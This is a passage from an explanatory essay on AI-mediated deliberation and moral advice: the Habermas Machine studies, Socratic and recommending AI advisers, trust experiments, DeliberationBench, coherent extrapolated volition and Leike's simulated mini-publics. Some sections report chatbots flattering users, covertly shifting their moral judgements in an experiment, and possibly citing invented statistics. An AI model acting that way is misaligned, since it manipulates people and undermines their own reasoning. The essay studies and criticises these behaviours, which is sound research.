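To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critiques or revisions. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

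The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

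This modest advantage over amateurs does not show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needs seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. The underlying models are now very old. In 2024, the fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than a prompted version of the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that result may not hold for current models.

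### Critiques and changes of opinion

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the system that had not been given the critiques. The groups preferred the statements that took the critiques into account, even after the researchers adjusted for statement length. This is good evidence that the critiques made the statements better in participants' view.

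Participants also rated their positions before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

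In a control experiment, participants in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as an unmediated exchange of views, but the participants could not reply to one another. The comparison therefore shows that judging a shared statement brought people closer together than reading opinions did, but not that the machine does better than a conversation. In an exploratory finding, opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation, whoever writes the statement.

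After 60% of discussions, participants said that their view had not changed, and after 30% they said that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after 67% they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the better expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's wording. Some of the machine's success may come from good writing, or from adding qualifications that people already accepted but had not thought to include.

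### Majorities and minorities

A system built to win endorsement could write only what the majority wants. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the position of the group statement. If the majority's opinions sat at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.7 would give the minority a weight of 0.3.

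Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was also 0.29, and it rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. This suggests that the minority objected to the first statement and the system responded. However, the measure is rough, since a text's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of their positions. It also captures only a statement's position, so a statement could move towards the minority by becoming more hesitant, without including any of the minority's arguments.

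Although the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, opinions moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not shift further in that direction, so Tessler and colleagues think mere exposure to the majority's view does not explain the movement.

A minority could also lose out earlier in the process if the model predicts its members' rankings badly. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, a sensible safeguard that would also help people understand how the system chooses a statement.

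### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. The process included no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage.

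The main results were similar to the earlier ones, and on some questions opinion moved the same way across the groups. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of rising support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

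One possible explanation is that the machine's statements leaned towards one side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far the statements leaned and how far opinions moved. That counts against a crude bias, though a statement can also persuade by its wording or by leaving out an argument. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the experiment cannot separate the machine's effect from the effect of just thinking about prisons for 15 minutes.

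Tessler and colleagues hope to extend the method to much larger groups. In the 2026 paper, they imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if a minority had one or two members at each table, its view might weaken slightly at each stage, and little of it might remain in the final statement. The researchers have not tested this design.

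Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, noted that only the design team had used the machine, in its own experiments. Others have since built on the idea. For example, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants have to keep reading and writing even when a machine mediates.

### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández argues that the design wrongly equates deliberation with agreement. In Habermas's later work, participants have to be open to reaching agreement, but a discussion can go well without it, and its results remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine, by contrast, fails unless it produces an agreed statement, and that it treats this statement as final.

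Tessler and colleagues offer a partial answer in their 2026 paper. They use "common ground" in a sense from linguistics, for what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A group statement can therefore report that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and the group can treat it as a proposal for further discussion. But the system chooses drafts by predicting how highly people will rank them, so a frank account of a disagreement will win only if people prefer it to something vaguer that they can all accept. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

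Palomo Hernández also calls the Habermas Machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because the system maximises the group's expected agreement. That describes the main version of its 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine itself, which counts rankings. His underlying complaint, which applies to both, is that deliberation should help people work out through public argument what their preferences ought to be, but people using either system do this alone.

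The lack of direct exchange is harder to defend. A resident who thinks families should look after their own can read that "some members worry about people with no relatives nearby", but he can't ask the nurse what she would do about her father, and she can't ask him whether he has ever cared for anyone. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the friction of such exchanges helps people understand the values behind a disagreement. He points out that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

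Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy has advantages, since people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. Their participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Many said they had learned about other viewpoints. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer, and consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs them. They suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to draft statements, which seems more promising than replacing the discussion. Researchers could test this by comparing group discussions with and without such drafts.

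### Trust in the machine

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. They argue that participants in the experiments may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this impression may rest on a misunderstanding of its designers' choices, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT. The designers chose the voting rule, for example, and participants might regard the winning statement as less authoritative if they knew that a different rule could have picked another one.

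Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. To find out how much this mattered, researchers could show people identical statements and vary only whether the label names a person or an AI system. Jang and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated citizens and found that the labels had large effects. People could respond differently, and an AI label could make them view the statements less favorably. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, use a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans to study an "AI penalty", a lower willingness to take part in deliberation that involves AI.

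Tessler and colleagues do not discuss the letter in their 2026 paper, which they first presented before the letter appeared. They worry mainly that people will trust the system too little, and they recommend explaining how it works and publishing evidence of its performance. Good explanations could also help with excessive trust if they describe the designers' choices as choices and don't just assure people that the process is fair.

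### Can a language model take part in discourse?

According to Habermas, a person who says something to others claims that it is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge these claims. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots cannot make such claims as people do, because they have no direct experience of the world, no place in a community of equals and no inner life to be sincere about. A chatbot may change its answer when someone challenges it, but it cannot take responsibility for what it said. Monti therefore calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform communication without being communicative agents.

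If Monti is right, a language model cannot be one of the people whose agreement makes a norm valid under Habermas's discourse principle. This is a serious objection to simulated participants, but a weaker one to the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements and doesn't vote on them. A resolution expresses a committee's view if the members adopt it, even if the secretary who drafted it doesn't believe it.

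Monti's account of how chatbots influence people is more relevant. People work out what they want partly through the words available to them, and a chatbot that supplies those words can change how they understand their own needs. When participants preferred the machine's statement to their own text, it may have put their thoughts into better words, or they may have adopted its framing of the question. Writing critiques gives participants some protection, because they can object to a phrase before the final vote.

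Even with a perfectly neutral drafter, the procedure would not meet Habermas's demand that people test norms together, because participants respond only to the statement, not to one another. This is the main obstacle, and a different design could remove it without making the machine any more like a person.

Habermas, who died in March 2026, also distanced himself from the project. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

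### What a shared statement shows about a moral question

When five people endorse a statement, they show that they can all accept its wording. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. People might endorse "the town should support families while spending responsibly" and still disagree about whether to pay for someone to look after the nurse's father. Researchers could check for this by asking them afterwards to apply the statement to particular cases. If they split as they did before, the statement has hidden their disagreement without resolving it.

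People's rankings of the drafts don't show why they accept them. "Low incomes" won in the town because it was nobody's last choice. Residents 4 and 5 may have come to think that poorer families have a fair claim to help, or they may have settled for the cheaper scheme to keep their taxes down. The Schulze method would choose the same statement either way, but only the first explanation involves a moral judgement. In the experiments, participants rated the quality of each argument separately from their agreement with it. This helps a little in telling the two motives apart, but a person can recognise a good argument and still vote for their own interests.

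If deliberation is treated as evidence of what is right, an endorsed statement matters when the process makes people less likely to be mistaken. Critiques might do this by exposing an error or a forgotten group. But the machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 paper, they suggest giving participants an AI source of balanced information but warn that it could steer them. The assembly's opinions on prisons shifted in a consistent direction without any expert evidence, but it would take a further argument to show that the direction was right.

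Habermas's principle also raises the question of who took part. The assembly matched the population on demographic measures, but some people have much more at stake than others in whether the country reduces its prison population or admits more asylum seekers. Prisoners and people hoping to claim asylum are among those most affected, and the sample was not designed to include them. Each participant's vote counted equally, however much the outcome would affect that person. Tessler and colleagues recognise that decisions affect people outside the discussion and hope that larger groups would reduce the problem. Larger groups could include more of the people most affected, but those people would still be a small minority of the voters.

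An endorsed statement could also help make a decision legitimate to people who disagree with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that deliberative democrats judge legitimacy by the quality of the reasoning. By that standard, the critiques contribute more than the votes, because the system must respond to the objections in them. But participants cannot easily tell whether a particular objection had any effect.

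*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. The system would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause without it and compare the two versions. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and people would have to ratify the final text. Zaghouani has yet to test the design. If it works, a carer who objected to the wages in the town's scheme could find out whether her objection had changed the statement and, if not, demand a reason.

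## AI as an adviser in one person's moral reasoning

An AI adviser works with one person, who makes the decision alone and is responsible for it, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to vote on. Philosophers have proposed two main designs for such an adviser. One recommends an answer based on the user's own values, and the other questions the user and leaves the answer to her. Current chatbots can do either, and researchers have begun to measure what people think of AI moral advice and how it affects their opinions.

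### An adviser that recommends an answer

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information or time. Someone who cares about the environment may put a paper cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. The proposed adviser would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best meets the moral criteria she gave it. It could also rank the alternatives. Giubilini and Savulescu compare it to an app that finds cheap restaurants nearby, with animal welfare added to the search. If a user couldn't state her principles, the adviser could ask what she thinks is right in various cases and infer rules from her answers, much as GenEth does with ethicists.

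Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on Firth's ideal observer. It would be consistent, unemotional and impartial unless the user instructed it otherwise. Firth's observer has one verdict for everyone, but this adviser's verdicts are conditional on the user's principles, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get opposite advice. To avoid helping people act on vicious principles, experts would build in basic limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing or stealing is occasionally right and that the adviser would be unreliable in those cases.

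They also answer the objection that morality needs emotion. In their view, emotions mostly serve as quick substitutes for calculations people have no time to make, and the adviser could do those calculations properly. They concede that the adviser could not replace the emotions involved in endorsing a judgement, and that people also need emotions to act on one.

### An assistant that asks questions

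Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this design makes the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She doesn't need to understand how the recommendation follows from her values, so she might reason no better than before if the machine broke down. The design also doesn't encourage her to question those values.

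Giubilini and Savulescu partly anticipated this, expecting some recommendations to surprise people into reflection. A user who asks for utilitarian advice might be told to give half her income to charity, then decide to give a third or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. This works when the advice is unwelcome, but a user who likes the advice has no such reason to reconsider.

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant with no moral values built in. The user would give her own answer first, the assistant would look for weaknesses in it, and she would make the final decision. The assistant would check her factual claims, point out ambiguous words and show her where her argument is invalid or contradicts something else she believes. It would also warn her if she was too tired or hungry to think well. After she decided, it could advise her on how to carry out her decision.

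Neutrality would be hard because the assistant has to choose which weaknesses to raise. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" Early opponents of slavery would often have faced that question, and Lara and Deckers use changing views of slavery to argue that machines must leave room for moral progress. They also expect people to trust the assistant more than a human partner and to find its arguments harder to resist. They consider this an advantage, but it is one only if the arguments are good.

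### The same dilemma with each design

Suppose the nurse with the frail father consults both advisers. She tells the recommending adviser that her father's welfare and the patients' welfare matter equally to her. It finds that the clinic has no other applicant, that a carer could visit her father every day and that she could afford to fly home twice a year. It recommends going for one year with daily care for her father, and ranks staying at home last. If she says her father's welfare matters three times as much as the patients', the adviser ranks staying first.

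The Socratic assistant begins by asking the daughter what she thinks she should do. She says she should stay, because a daughter must look after her father. It asks what "look after" means and whether a paid carer could do it. She replies that he would still be lonely. It asks how often she sees him now, and she admits that her shifts leave only Sundays. Then it reminds her that she once defended a cousin who emigrated while his mother was ill. She might decide that the cousin was wrong, or that her own duty is narrower than she thought. The assistant doesn't recommend a choice, but she ends with a better idea of what she believes and why.

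An adviser that recommends a choice suits someone who knows what she values but lacks facts, like the woman with the paper cup. The nurse is mainly unsure how much weight her father's claim should have against the patients', and the adviser can't recommend anything until she has decided that.

Even if she supplied it, her answer might be different a week later. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people reconstruct their priorities in each situation rather than applying a fixed set of values. The inconsistent answers in the repeated survey about kidney patients support this. Liu and colleagues add that built-in limits can conflict with a user's reasonable values. For example, a rule against racial discrimination might block advice to someone who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

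They also compare the user to the student who asked Sartre for advice. Sartre thought that people who choose an adviser already have a fair idea of what the adviser will say. Someone who picks the Catholic version of the software over the utilitarian one has likewise already made part of the decision.

### Advice from a columnist and from GPT-4

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch of the University of Pennsylvania compared his replies to 20 readers' dilemmas with GPT-4's. They showed GPT-4 one of his columns so that it would write in a similar style.

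The first study, run in autumn 2023, included 100 online participants, 69 MBA students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. The participants did not know who had written which reply. Some rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. The expert panel's average rating was just under 5. Others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. Overall, they chose GPT-4's reply 57% of the time. The online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts prefer either source.

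The second study divided 642 online participants into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become much less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. But the study also asked the first group a different question, whose advice they would want, while the other two groups judged which text was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's reply more useful and still want to talk to a person. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The other two groups are easier to compare because they answered the same question, and naming the sources reduced the share choosing AI by about 7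 percentage points.

For four of the dilemmas, participants were less likely to choose AI after seeing the replies. These were less emotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Terwiesch recalls that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average". Both explanations are plausible, but neither implies that the advice was right. Readers may like an average view because it is close to their own, and Meincke and colleagues could not separate the quality of the advice from the quality of the writing. The participants were also judging advice given to strangers, which they would never have to follow themselves. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may well do better, but higher ratings would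 still not show that their advice was right.

### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues suggested a moral version, and a comparative one that asks whether people judge the machine's moral reasoning to be at least as good as a person's. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, reported that GPT-4 passed the comparative version. American adults who did not know the source rated its moral evaluations above people's on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good.

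Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, examined how people's guesses about who wrote an answer relate to whether they agree with it. They collected yes-or-no judgements with written justifications from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models on 60 scenarios. Some scenarios had no moral content, while others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley, or "personal" ones, such as pushing a man off a bridge. Another 153 people guessed who had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They received a small payment for each correct guess.

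Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They suspected a machine when an answer was long and had no typos, or when it used the word "appropriate", which the models often copied from the question. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos, participants identified the source less accurately, with accuracy below 60% for personal dilemmas.

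In personal dilemmas, participants agreed with the models' answers more than with people's. They preferred the human answers in scenarios without moral content and had no significant preference in impersonal dilemmas. But across all three types of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group.

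Participants guessed the source themselves, so they may also have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to a machine. Answers about saving lives and counting deaths drew more disagreement, and people may expect such reasoning from AI, though the models were no more utilitarian than the human participants. The Pennsylvania experiment is better evidence of bias because the researchers decided who saw the sources. It suggests that the bias is real but fairly small.

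A bias against AI could protect people from bad advice, but only when they know where the advice comes from. It could also make them dismiss a good argument. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before revealing the source, and note that this raises questions about manipulation. Telling people in advance that they will learn the source afterwards would remove most of the deception.

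### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

Ratings of AI advice show whether people like it, but not whether it influences them well. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging this influence by comparing it with the opinion shifts in deliberative polls. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion about it.

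The preregistered experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and how AI chatbots should behave. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The discussions averaged ten minutes.

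For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared how far the average rating moved after the chatbot conversations with how far it had moved in the original poll. The two sets of shifts were related, both for the three polls on political issues (*p* = 0.02) and for the one on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). There was no such relationship in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although participants enjoyed some of them much more than others.

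This result contrasts with that of the simulated Koreans, who ended up on the opposite side from the real Shin-Kori panel. A model that is bad at predicting citizens' conclusions may still give them some of the information and arguments that change people's views in a deliberative poll.

But correlation is a loose measure of agreement. Suppose a poll raised support for three proposals by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points, and chatbot conversations changed it by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The correlation would be perfect, even though the chatbot lowered support for two proposals where the poll raised it. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant lean for or against every proposal. Comparing the six models wouldn't reveal such a lean either if they all shared it.

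The polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it about the same. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. Another possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll have to answer opponents in person.

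### Whether a match shows good influence

Hewitt and colleagues claim only that a match with deliberative polls is some initial evidence of good influence. They warn developers not to train models to match the polls, and accept that a model could produce the same shift in opinion in a completely different way. For example, a deliberative poll might increase support for a carbon tax because people learn how it works, while a chatbot might produce the same increase by citing an invented statistic. The benchmark would score the two the same, although only the poll respects people's ability to judge for themselves.

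It is also unclear from the experiment how much the chatbots contributed. The control group talked about travel, so it had little reason to think about the issue, yet Hewitt and colleagues say this control rules out the effect of people thinking about the issue on their own. A better control would have people write about the proposals alone for ten minutes, like the sealed monologues in the Korean study. If their opinions moved in the same direction, less of the change could be attributed to the chatbot.

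The polls are also an imperfect standard. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. They also point out that a well-informed model might sometimes reach a better conclusion than the poll and score badly for it.

The benchmark seems most useful as a warning. If a model moved users away from the result of a careful poll, especially in a direction that benefited its developer, researchers would have good reason to read the conversations. A match with the poll is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on a moral question. Better information about a benefit reform can correct a mistake about who would receive the benefit, but a panel with all the facts could still weigh the interests of the poor unfairly.

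### Deferring to a machine

Trusting a doctor's diagnosis seems sensible, but trusting someone else's judgment that an act is right seems worse, because a good person should understand why it is right. If the nurse goes abroad only because an adviser told her to, she may do the right thing but be unable to explain it to her father. Lara and Deckers call this kind of trust "blind faith".

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that people already rely on those they regard as moral experts. Their adviser would also apply the user's own principles, which makes following it more like trusting an accountant than obeying a priest. This is a good answer when the principles are clear and only the facts are complicated, but it is less convincing when the principles conflict, because the adviser must then either settle the moral question for the user or hand it back. Liu and colleagues add that users are less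 passive than Lara and Deckers suppose, since they can reject the advice, ignore it or get a second opinion.

These arguments all assume that people know when they are following advice, but often they may not. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that an early ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that people's judgements followed it even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, and they can't easily correct for an influence they think they have resisted.

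Later models are also inconsistent, since some of their verdicts on Reddit posts changed when the posts were reworded. Human advisers are inconsistent too, but friends usually disagree openly, so a person who asks several of them learns that the question is hard. Someone who asks a chatbot once gets one confident answer and has no reason to suspect that a different wording would have produced another. Asking the chatbot for the best case on each side would help. Krügel and colleagues recommend training users, because telling them that the adviser is a chatbot was not enough.

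### Better reasoning or different answers

Experiments since then disagree about when AI advice has an effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. The advice did not influence all decisions, especially those based on negative emotions. People's susceptibility to it was unrelated to their trust in AI.

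*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people whether or not it included an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports instead that AI answers had little influence on their own but changed people's judgments when they included reasoning. It interprets this as genuine updating rather than a response to social pressure, though people can sincerely accept a bad argument.

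*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Fifty-three people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally convincing. The sample was small, and most chatbots have no such instructions. But since the chatbot could shift judgements in either direction, a lasting change of mind is not evidence of better reasoning.

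People can also like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. One possible explanation is that a flattering adviser supports what people already meant to do, which would earn it good ratings without changing their donations.

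None of these results shows whether people reason better after using an adviser, which matters for the worry about lost skill and especially for the Socratic design. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it made them better at deciding for themselves. Researchers could test whether it does by assigning people to a recommending adviser, a Socratic assistant or no help for several weeks, then giving everyone new dilemmas to work through alone. Graders could score the reasoning against criteria like those in *MoReBench*. If the critics are right about lost skill, people who had used the recommending adviser should do worst.

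The comparison should also include conversations with other people. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects to treating AI as an oracle with the right answers, because the known way people improve morally is by discussing moral questions with one another. A private adviser could replace some of that discussion or lead to more of it. In the nurse's case, a Socratic assistant's most useful question might be whether she has talked to her father about what he wants.

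## Proposals to let simulated deliberation settle value questions

Some researchers have proposed going beyond advice that a person can ignore and letting the result of a simulation guide what an AI system does. The questions range from whether a chatbot should tell a racist joke to what humanity would want from a machine far more capable than people. They propose this mainly because nobody can convene real people for every such question, and because people's present views on some questions may be badly mistaken.

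### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal engineers should give a superintelligent AI if they could reliably give it any goal. He proposes that the AI first work out what humanity would want after better-informed reflection, and then act where people's wishes would agree.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has respected his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* extrapolates a single person's volition by asking what they would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to consider how people would influence one another as they matured,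 and who they wish they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation, and the nurse's dilemma can illustrate them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. It is short if she would want to go as soon as she heard that a carer could visit her father daily, medium if she would need long study and argument to see the point, and long if the result would make no sense to her as she is now. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would regret either choice. Spread is unpredictability, as when slightly different reflections would lead her to opposite choices. When muddle and spread are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or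 shut down safely rather than guess. Many moral dilemmas are hard because they produce muddle and spread, so the procedure would probably help least in cases like hers.

The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

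The best argument for the proposal is that programmers who choose an AI's values themselves will build in their own moral mistakes, and people once thought slavery was normal. Yudkowsky asks what advice one could give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building the first superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. It would be useless to tell them to adopt liberal principles, but they might accept advice to distrust their present views, work out what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone else in the calculation. They would want an American atheist to follow the same advice, so Yudkowsky follows it too. The result need not be permanent, since the AI may first discover that people want a different procedure or no such AI at all.

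This is a strong argument against writing in a fixed list of principles. But the terrorists accept the procedure partly because they expect reflection to lead everyone to Islam, and the atheist presumably expects something else. They can't both be right, and whoever turns out to be wrong may reject the result, so agreement on the procedure may not last.

Yudkowsky does not think people should treat one another this way. If Fred hears the argument about the boxes and still wants box A, his friend should let him have it, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere. Current language models have also predicted people's views badly, so the same restraint seems appropriate for them.

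### Training a model on recorded mini-publics

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a more modest proposal that engineers could try with existing technology. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike (2023) suggests training a language model to imitate mini-publics. He notes that company staff decide how a chatbot answers a question about abortion, and he fears that commercial incentives will settle such questions if nobody designs a better process.

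| Step | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect questions | People pick out chatbot conversations that turn on values, such as grey areas in a content policy | People can separate questions of value from questions of fact |
| Record deliberation | People with varied backgrounds study the questions with an AI assistant, discuss them and decide | The assistant informs them without steering them |
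| Train the model | The model learns to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions | Such a description captures how the person argues and what changes their mind |
| Simulate | Copies of the model with different backgrounds debate a new question, and a voting rule or a compromise produces an answer | The model's imitation holds up on new questions, and the rule combines views fairly |

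The case for simulated deliberation is mostly about scale. A real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while a chatbot faces millions of value questions. Leike calculated that GPT-3.5 cost about 200 times less than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage, so a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated discussion. He imagines a button that would let users dispute any ChatGPT answer by starting a simulated mini-public, whose debate they could read or join. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the model's training.

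The third step carries most of the risk. Leike suggests three ways to check it. Engineers could measure how well the model predicts the recorded text, though that mostly tests its choice of words. The participants could rate how well it represents them. Researchers could also compare simulated decisions with those of real mini-publics, which is the best test and the most expensive. Simulated citizens failed a test of this kind on the Shin-Kori reactors. The researchers had not trained those models on recorded deliberation, so the failure doesn't rule out Leike's design, but it does mean the design needs to pass such a test before anyone relies on it. Leike himself listed as a weakness that people who change their minds are difficult to simulate.

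In an ordinary vote, a majority can override a minority that cares a great deal, so Leike considers quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits. A member with nine credits could cast three votes on one question or one vote on each of nine. Real voters might secretly trade their votes, but engineers can stop simulated ones from doing so. Leike also considers making the simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, and accepts that this would make them less faithful copies.

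Leike describes the proposal as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he wants the model to represent the values people hold now. When those values change, someone would have to record new deliberations, so the model's moral progress would be no faster than people's. This avoids much, but not all, of Yudkowsky's speculation about future selves. Leike also wants the simulated participants to handle questions that need expert knowledge, and he points out that education tends to change people's values, so a model of a retired bus driver who has mastered pharmacology may no longer represent retired bus drivers.

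### Approximating an agreement

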